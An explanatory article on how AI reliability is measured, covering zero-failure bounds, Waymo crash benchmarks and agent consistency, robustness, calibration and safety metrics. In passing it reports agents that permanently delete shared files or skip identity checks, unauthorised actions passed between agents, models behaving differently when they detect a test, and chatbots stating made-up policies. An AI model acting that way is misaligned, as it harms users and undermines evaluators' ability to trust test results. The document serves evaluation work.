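# Measuring the reliability of AI systems: tests for drift, bias, hallucination and multi-agent failure

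## What is needed to turn a kind of failure into a measurement

Measuring an AI system's reliability means estimating how often it fails at its job under specified conditions. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, reactors and railway signals. The practice is newer for AI, and it tends to start from a complaint too vague to test.

If an airline's staff say that their customer-service assistant has become unreliable, they could mean at least four things. Each needs its own test, because an assistant can pass any one of these tests and fail the other three. The assistant may answer refund questions differently since the vendor's last update, which has to be tested by putting the same questions to the old and new versions. It may give worse help to customers with foreign names, which can be tested with pairs of requests that differ only in the name. It may state refund rules that do not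 exist, so someone has to check its answers against the airline's policy. Or the assistant may be several programs working together, one of which drops the travel date when it hands the request on, and someone can find that only by reading the record of their messages.

Surveys have the same problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI. That category combined hallucinations, other inaccuracies and the burden of checking the output.

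### What the words cover

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a search engine or a booking database. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task, exchange messages or check one another. A trace is the full record of the messages and actions of an agent or multi-agent system on one task. A judge model is an AI model that scores or labels another model's output, usually because there is too much for people to read.

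Drift is a change over time. The inputs can change, as when a hospital starts to admit different patients. The right answers can change while the inputs stay the same, as when an airline rewrites its refund policy. The system itself can also change, as when the vendor replaces the model. A monitor that checks only the inputs will miss the other two kinds of drift. People also use the word for change within a single long conversation, which a test has to measure over turns rather than months. Rabanser and colleagues recount how the persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat drifted in 2023, sometimes into hostility or professions of attachment, until Microsoft capped the length of conversations.

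Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people. (Statisticians use the word for any systematic error, whether or not it involves groups.) The difference may be in whom the system selects, how often it errs about each group, the quality of its help, or what its text says about people. A system can show one of these differences without the others. For example, a hiring tool could select men and women at equal rates and still make more mistakes about women. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that the long dispute over the right formula for fairness is mostly about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for outsiders to join. The designers of a bias test therefore have to specify which difference it measures.

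A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the given sources do not support. A system can have either fault without the other. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, which leads a technician to make a wrong repair. A check for support would miss this error because the statement matches its source, but a check for truth would catch it. Air Canada's chatbot would have failed both checks when it told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages.

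Multi-agent failure is the loosest of the four terms. It covers facts lost when one agent summarises for the next, groups of agents that settle on the same wrong answer, a coordinator's mistake that spreads to every agent, and unauthorised actions taken after a permission has passed through several agents. It also tends to include one agent's ordinary errors that have nothing to do with the other agents. Separating those out requires a comparison with a single agent on the same task. Pan and colleagues warn that adding agents does not by itself make a system more reliable.

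### What a reliability claim has to state

The classical definition of reliability comes from engineering. In *RELIABILITY*, a NASA teaching note, Adams defines it as the probability that an item will do its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A claim that leaves out the probability, the job, the period or the conditions is incomplete. Adams's example of a complete claim is that an aircraft navigation set has a reliability of 0.9991 for the next 10 hours of flight, with the required operation set out in a named document. He adds that even this claim should come with an interval to show the uncertainty.

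The period matters because products with the same average lifetime can have different chances of failing within it. Adams imagines two manufacturers whose products both last 100 hours on average. Manufacturer A's products fail at a constant rate, so their chance of surviving a 10-hour job is e^(−10/100), or 0.905. Manufacturer B's lifetimes follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 40 hours, so their chance of surviving the same job is 0.988. A's product is about eight times as likely to fail on the job. An AI model's average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can hide differences of this kind, which is why Pan and colleagues call mean task success the least informative way to report results.

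They hold that a reliability claim means something only if it rests on a failure definition, operating conditions and evidence.

The failure definition is the written rule for which events count as failures. It has to cover bad conduct as well as bad results, since an agent can complete a refund correctly after skipping the identity check. Pan and colleagues would also count a system as successful when it lacks grounds for an answer and passes the question to a person. An airline that bought the system to reduce its phone queue might well count that as a failure. Adams writes that one person's success may be another's failure, and he leaves the choice to the customer.

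Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings for which the claim is meant to hold. A navigation set's specification lists them, but they are much harder to define for an agent that may encounter any web page or request, which is one reason the classical definition fits agents badly. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it may no longer apply if someone changes the prompt, the model or a tool.

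Turning a count of failures into a rate also requires the exposure, which is the number of chances to fail. Suppose a bank receives 40 complaints about its chatbot and 10 about its phone assistant. If the chatbot handled 200,000 conversations and the phone assistant 5,000, the rates are 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, so the phone assistant's complaint rate is ten times as high despite its lower count. Without the exposure, a high count could mean that a system is unreliable or just that it is heavily used. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use collections of AI incident reports to sort causes but decline to compute failure rates from them.

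The unit of exposure is also a choice. Miles suit a car, but Adams notes that the natural unit for a car's starter is the attempt to start. For agents, the choice of unit can change how reliable they seem. An agent that errs on 1 percent of its tool calls sounds dependable, but if a task takes 30 calls, any error spoils it and the errors are independent, the agent will fail about 26 percent of its tasks.

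### Constructs, and tests that are repeatable and wrong

When people complain that an AI system is biased, they are describing an abstract property, which social scientists call a construct. Researchers can't observe constructs such as bias or socioeconomic status directly, so they measure something concrete, such as selection decisions or income, and infer the construct from it. Each inference rests on assumptions. A test is valid to the extent that it measures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach proposed that computer scientists adopt this approach because they saw people in the field treating constructs as identical to the things used to measure them.

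A measurement should be both repeatable and correct. Social scientists call repeatability "reliability", but engineers use that word for the system under test, so it is clearer to call tests repeatable and use "reliability" only for systems. Some tests are not even repeatable. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year.

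A repeatable test can still be wrong, and the error is harder to notice. American health systems use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Many of these models predict what each patient will cost and use that as a measure of need. The same records can yield the same score every time. But cost also reflects access to care, and Black patients had far lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18 percent of the patients picked for the programme were Black, a smaller share than expected given the state of health in the United States. Rerunning the model would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with patients' actual health, which the model had not used.

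Tests of AI agents have had the same problem. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, originally had 50 airline tasks, and Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. With a wrong key, a right answer counts as a failure on every run. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, also improved noticeably, because some of the apparent overconfidence had come from confident, correct answers that were marked wrong.

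Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out a procedure for measuring a construct, using text that demeans social groups as their example. The researcher first decides which groups to include and writes an explicit definition, then lists observable signs, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Only then does the researcher choose annotators, write their instructions and decide how to combine the results. This order lets people who know nothing about classifiers debate the definition. A test that is valid for one population or purpose needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

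Current practice falls well short of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53 percent offered evidence of validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a sample of 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged a kappa of only 0.52, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but 16 percent is low even allowing for that disagreement.

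Judge models need the same scrutiny, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory to them. The most important question is whether their errors are random or systematic. Random errors tend to average out over many items, but systematic errors do not. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. A researcher who collected a million profiles would get a very precise but wrong estimate of the height difference between men and women. Similarly, a judge model that favoured long answers would bias a comparison between a terse system and a wordy one, however many answers it scored.

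### What a test without failures rules out

Even a valid test yields only a sample, and the result people most often misread is zero failures. Surgeons faced this problem before AI developers did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death, and explained a rule from a 1983 paper by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

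If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for n above about 30, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is close to 3/n. With 300 such trials, the bound is 1 percent. A system with a failure rate above 1 percent would complete 300 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that the failure rate is 1 percent, or that it has a 95 percent chance of being lower.

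| Clean trials | 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound | Failures still possible per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | 100 |

None of the published surgical series contained a major vascular injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

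Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the argument to safety tests, in which testers send a model requests designed to draw out harmful answers. Ruling out a harmful-answer rate of 1 percent takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is large enough for that but far too small for rarer harms. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59 percent of the time.

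All of this assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. If a tester writes 30 prompts and makes ten paraphrases of each, and the paraphrases succeed or fail together, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 10 percent. Running one prompt 300 times bounds the failure rate only for that prompt. Repetition is still necessary, though. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports safety failures at a rate of about 5.5 percent on fixed prompts at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. At that rate, three independent runs will all be free of failures 84 percent of the time, so a tester who stops at three will usually miss the problem.

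The match with real use is the weaker assumption. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17 percent drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 12 percent relied entirely on data that was readily available. Such data can mislead. For example, people who write mathematics exams for use without calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Every prompt in the test then shares one hidden cause, and Kaur argues that extra prompts therefore add much less information than their number suggests.

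What a clean result shows also depends on how reliably failures are detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked whenever a report lists zero events. If a judge model catches only half of all failures, 300 trials with no detected failures rule out failure rates above 2 percent, compared with 1 percent if it caught them all.

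### Questions to put to every case

Readers of any published failure rate should ask what counted as a failure, how many chances the system had to fail, what the rate was compared with, who judged the failures, and how the result relates to harm when the system is in use.

A 3 percent error rate may be alarming or excellent, depending on the error rate of the previous version or of the staff who did the job before. This comparison is easy to forget, and only about a third of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with a human baseline. Wallach and colleagues point out that linguists, members of the groups concerned and paid online workers bring different knowledge to the same text, so the choice of judges can affect the count.

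Harm is the hardest thing to infer from a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80 percent of their tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the frequency of failures by their average severity, which would distinguish these two agents. This works less well when most failures are trivial and a very few are catastrophic, because a test of ordinary size may include no catastrophic failures and so greatly underestimate the average severity.

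## Driverless cars: counting failures per mile

Reliability engineering applies more directly to driverless cars than to any other AI system because their task is clear, miles driven are a natural measure of exposure, and American regulators require companies to report many failures.

California collects reports of disengagements from cars still in testing. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, which occurs when the technology fails or when the test driver has to take over to keep the car safe. Min, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, modelled the reports from December 2017 to November 2019 car by car. Pan and colleagues later reanalysed the same records, which contain 479 disengagements, with a simpler model that used monthly totals for four companies (Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox).

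### Rates and trends

Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile of the four companies. It had the most in total, 224 of the 479, but it also drove the most miles. Zoox had only 58 disengagements, but its rate per mile was about seven times Waymo's.

To estimate trends as well as rates, Pan and colleagues fitted this model for each company m and month t:

N_mt ~ Poisson(x_mt · exp(α_m + β_m t))

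Here N is the number of disengagements, x is the number of miles driven, α sets the company's starting rate and β is its monthly trend. The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at some underlying rate. At a given rate, doubling the miles doubles the expected number of disengagements. The rate per mile changes by a factor of e^β each month. Engineers call a falling failure rate reliability growth, since it usually comes from finding and fixing faults.

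| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope β | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

The standard errors needed correcting because the counts varied more than the model assumed. The model uses a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its monthly counts should typically have fallen within about three of the prediction. To check this, Pan and colleagues squared the difference between each month's count and its prediction, then divided by the prediction. They added up the results and divided the sum by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. The result, φ,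 should be close to 1, but for Waymo it was 2.03, so the variance was about twice what the model assumed.

Statisticians call this overdispersion. It can occur when a company sends its fleet to harder streets or adds new cars, and several disengagements then happen close together. With φ near 2, Waymo's 224 disengagements provide only about as much evidence of a trend as 110 independent ones would.

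The correction multiplies each standard error by √φ. Waymo's slope of −0.021 would amount to a fall of about 40 percent over two years. With the uncorrected standard error of 0.011, the slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero, very close to the usual threshold for significance. Multiplying 0.011 by √2.03 gives 0.016, which puts the slope 1.3 standard errors below zero. The 95 percent interval runs from a monthly fall of about 5 percent to a monthly rise of about 1 percent, so the data are consistent with either improvement or no change. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than reported progress.

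Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction. Zoox drove only about 98,000 miles, so its flat slope is weak evidence either way. The correction does not explain the extra scatter, and monthly totals hide differences between individual cars. The car-by-car analysis by Min and colleagues also found reliability growth at some of the companies.

### Why a disengagement is a weak stand-in for danger

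*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the disengagement rate as a proxy for a car's reliability. This rate is attractive because disengagements are common enough to count, but it has serious faults as a measure of danger.

The test driver's judgement affects the count. A nervous driver may add to it by taking over when the car would have coped, and an inattentive one may sit through a near miss that is never counted. Companies may also interpret the term differently, as *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) warns, so some of the gap between Waymo and Zoox could come from their reporting rules. A company could also lower its rate just by testing on easier roads. Once a company removes the test driver, nobody is left to take over, so this measure is unavailable for the service that passengers use.

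A good trend does not guarantee a good record later. Cruise's rate fell by 7 percent a month in these data, but the company has since lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly document.

Waymo tried to measure harm more directly. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles, it simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not disengaged the system, and counted the simulated contacts alongside the real ones. This excludes harmless takeovers, but the result depends on how well the simulation predicts what other road users would have done. The method also can't identify hazards that the test driver failed to notice.

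Pan and colleagues advise against adding crashes to disengagements to get a larger sample, unless the analyst has an explicit model of severity. Suppose a company goes from 200 disengagements and 2 crashes one year to 150 disengagements and 10 crashes the next, over the same mileage. Its combined count falls from 202 to 160, even though it had five times as many crashes.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

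Crashes avoid the problem of the driver's judgement, but the worst of them are very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/n bound, with miles as the trials:

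n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. This does not settle the question of deaths. Their figure applies only if no one is killed over that distance, and it is based on a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas. It is also based on a car that does not change, but Waymo has released many versions of its software. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

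Its comparison with human drivers therefore uses outcomes that are more common:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human benchmark rate, cars covering the same distance would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 182. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 percent below the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48 percent below it and made up about half of Waymo's total.

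### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. These cover even trivial contact, and in 41 percent of them each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which leave out many minor crashes. Waymo therefore compares only crashes above a certain severity, such as those with an injury or an airbag deployment.

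Waymo bases its benchmark on police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles and a single company's fleet usually accounts for only one of them. Comparing the fleet's crashed vehicles with human drivers' crashes would make a fleet that crashed as often as humans look nearly twice as bad. Waymo also raises the benchmark's injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous.

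Each step is open to challenge. The allowance for unreported crashes is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without it, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent below the benchmark. Waymo makes no such allowance in the airbag comparison, which also shows an 82 percent reduction.

Another objection is that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passengers. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The airbag result makes it unlikely that empty seats explain much of the difference.

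A harder objection to answer is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also has evidence about old cars from a study of insurance claims led by the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. But nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo's advantage over them is unknown. The mileage data are also annual averages, so researchers can't adjust for time of day.

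Waymo chose these methods, but it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, its researchers judged which of the crashes reported by all driverless-car companies were serious enough that a human driver would have had to report them to the police. Of the 736 crashes, 22 percent met that standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

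Both comparisons find that Waymo crashes much less often than human drivers, but they differ on which cities show the largest reductions. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90 percent, compared with 71 percent in Phoenix and 65 percent in Los Angeles. The IIHS figures in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) are 35 percent for San Francisco, 76 percent for Phoenix and 71 percent for Los Angeles. Some difference is expected because the two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods. But Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little between its five cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the variation in Waymo's city results therefore comes from the benchmark, so those results deserve less confidence than the overall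 finding.

### The freeway suspension of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, reported in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a Waymo car seemed to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets.

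Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that NHTSA had already cited 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled thousands of cars in June for a software fix, and resumed in late July. In reliability terms, the update was a repair, and the November incidents showed that it had not fully worked.

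The 82 percent figure, however accurate, could not have included any of this, because the comparison counts only crashes and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. Waymo says that the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but that is weak reassurance about the danger to road workers. Even if the four cars' errors are treated as independent trials with no collisions, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a collision per error is 53 percent.

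*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. Driving more freeway miles would be an inefficient way to get that evidence, since a car can go a long way without meeting a closure. Closures are a better unit of exposure than miles. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 different closures and entered none of them, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000. The closures would have to be different because the cars share software and tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as the three on Route 101 did.

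## AI agents: running the same task many times

The same AI agent may rebook flights and repair spreadsheets, so its failure rate has no natural unit of measurement, like miles driven for a driverless car. Researchers therefore use a narrower test, in which they give an agent the same task several times and count how often it succeeds.

Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times out of eight is 0.9^8, or 43 percent. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which for this agent is above 99.99 percent when k is 8. Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that works, but an airline whose customers get one attempt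 each needs pass^k.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has an accuracy of 90 percent and an average pass^8 of 90 percent. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task has the same accuracy, but its pass^8 is 43 percent. The first agent's operator can find the tenth task and give it to a person, but the second agent could fail on any task.

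Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve metrics to measure differences like this one and applied them to agents built on 15 models. They published the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Why the classical definition does not carry over

The engineers' definition of reliability assumes that people know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will work under. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is settled for agents. An agent can produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. Its operating conditions, including the websites, tools and users around it, also keep changing.

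An agent that accepts any request has no single failure rate, even when everyone agrees on what a failure is, because the rate depends on the mix of requests and that mix isn't fixed. Suppose an airline's agent fails on 1 percent of bookings and 20 percent of refund disputes. Its overall failure rate is about 2 percent if disputes make up 5 percent of requests, and 10.5 percent if they make up half.

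Rabanser and colleagues reply that measurement can come before formal theory. They compare agent research to early software engineering, when engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates before they had mature models of reliability growth. That order seems sensible, but it means the resulting scores are not probabilities. An overall reliability score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent has an 87 percent chance of completing its task.

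The metrics fall under four headings that recur in standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and other dangerous technologies. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means knowing when failure is likely, and safety means keeping the harm from failures small. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, that they chose the metrics before running any experiments so that the results could not influence the choice.

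### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is:

(2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average of its task scores. A task scores 1 at p = 1 and 0.2², or 0.04, at p = 0.6 (three successes in five runs). An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy.

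The formula has a catch when the number of runs is small. An agent whose success depends on a coin flip has a true p of 0.5 and ought to score 0. In five runs, though, it can never succeed exactly half the time:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

With five runs, a coin-flipping agent's average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32, which is 6.4/32, or 0.2. In general, its expected score is 1 divided by the number of runs, so it would average 0.1 with ten runs. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable. For five runs, subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 removes the excess due to chance, on average.

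An earlier version of the metric had a different fault. The preprint's formula gave a task 0 whenever its five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. That formula is still in the March 2026 copy of Princeton University's *Methodology*. Outside readers noticed the mistake, and the university's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. The blog post's scores of 30 to 75 percent come from the old formula and are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected scores on the tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the new formula.

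Three other metrics cover how the agent works. The first compares how often it uses each type of action in different runs of a task. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's. The third measures how much the agent's use of resources, such as time and money, varies between runs. If the standard deviation of an agent's costs is half their average, it scores e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Outcomes, actions and resources each make up a third of the consistency score.

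### Robustness

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 percent to 72 percent scores 0.90. The researchers alter one condition at a time.

For the prompt test, another model rewrites each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. For the environment test, the researchers change the format of the data and tools, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM. For the fault test, they make tool calls fail with probability 0.2, through timeouts, server errors and the like. (Others inject faults into multi-agent systems to see whether errors spread.)

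The fault test exposes agents to few faults. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2 percent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no faults in about four tasks out of five. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle failing tools.

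The prompt test has the opposite weakness, because a rewritten request may not mean quite the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, a customer has three checked bags in the original request, but in the rewrite the customer will have "a few bags with me", three in total. That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results. An airline may charge for checked bags and not for others, so an agent could be right to treat the two requests differently.

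### Predictability

After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They use three metrics to compare these ratings with the actual results.

The calibration metric starts by sorting the answers into ten bins by stated confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

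calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The calibration score is 1 minus this error.

Discrimination is the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it completed than about a randomly chosen task it failed. Ties count as half, so an agent whose confidence is unrelated to its success scores 0.5.

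The Brier score combines the two. With confidence c between 0 and 1, and outcome y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is:

1 − average of (c − y)²

Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the difference with two code-reviewing agents. One says it is 70 percent confident about everything. The other says 95 percent when it is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. If both are right 70 percent of the time, their scores are:

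| | Always 70% | 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a team decide which reviews to check. With the second agent, which is less well calibrated, the team could accept the confident reviews and read the rest. Confidence scores like the second agent's would also let a model decline factual questions that it is likely to get wrong.

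A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objects to relying on what agents report about themselves, because the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary users of commercial models have no practical alternative, because they cannot see a model's internal probabilities.

### Safety, and why it stays out of the overall score

Safety here means only that an agent keeps to its rules and does little harm when it breaks them. For customer service, the rules include checking the customer's identity, charging the right amount and making no changes that the customer did not ask for. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads the trace of each task, lists violations and rates their severity. The researchers convert the worst violation in each task to a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and calculate:

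safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

If an agent breaks a rule in 4 percent of tasks and every violation is minor, with a weight of 0.25, its safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99. An agent that does serious damage in 1 percent of tasks gets the same score. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, because averaging would hide rare but serious damage. They treat safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

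All 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker have a higher safety score than overall score. Including safety in the overall score would therefore have made every agent look more reliable, even one that broke a rule in a third of its tasks.

The judge model remains a weak point. The reviewer on PREreview notes that nobody has fully established how reliable it is, and an error in its severity ratings would directly affect the score.

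### What the tests found

The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that people usually find easy but that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, checks whether the agent leaves the booking database in the right state. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026.

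Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nil on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On November 25, 2026, the tracker still had no model newer than May, so it cannot settle whether the pattern has continued. It gives these ranges for the 15 agents:

| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
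|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency in resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
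| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Mildness of violations (1 = harmless) | 0.39 | 0.88 |

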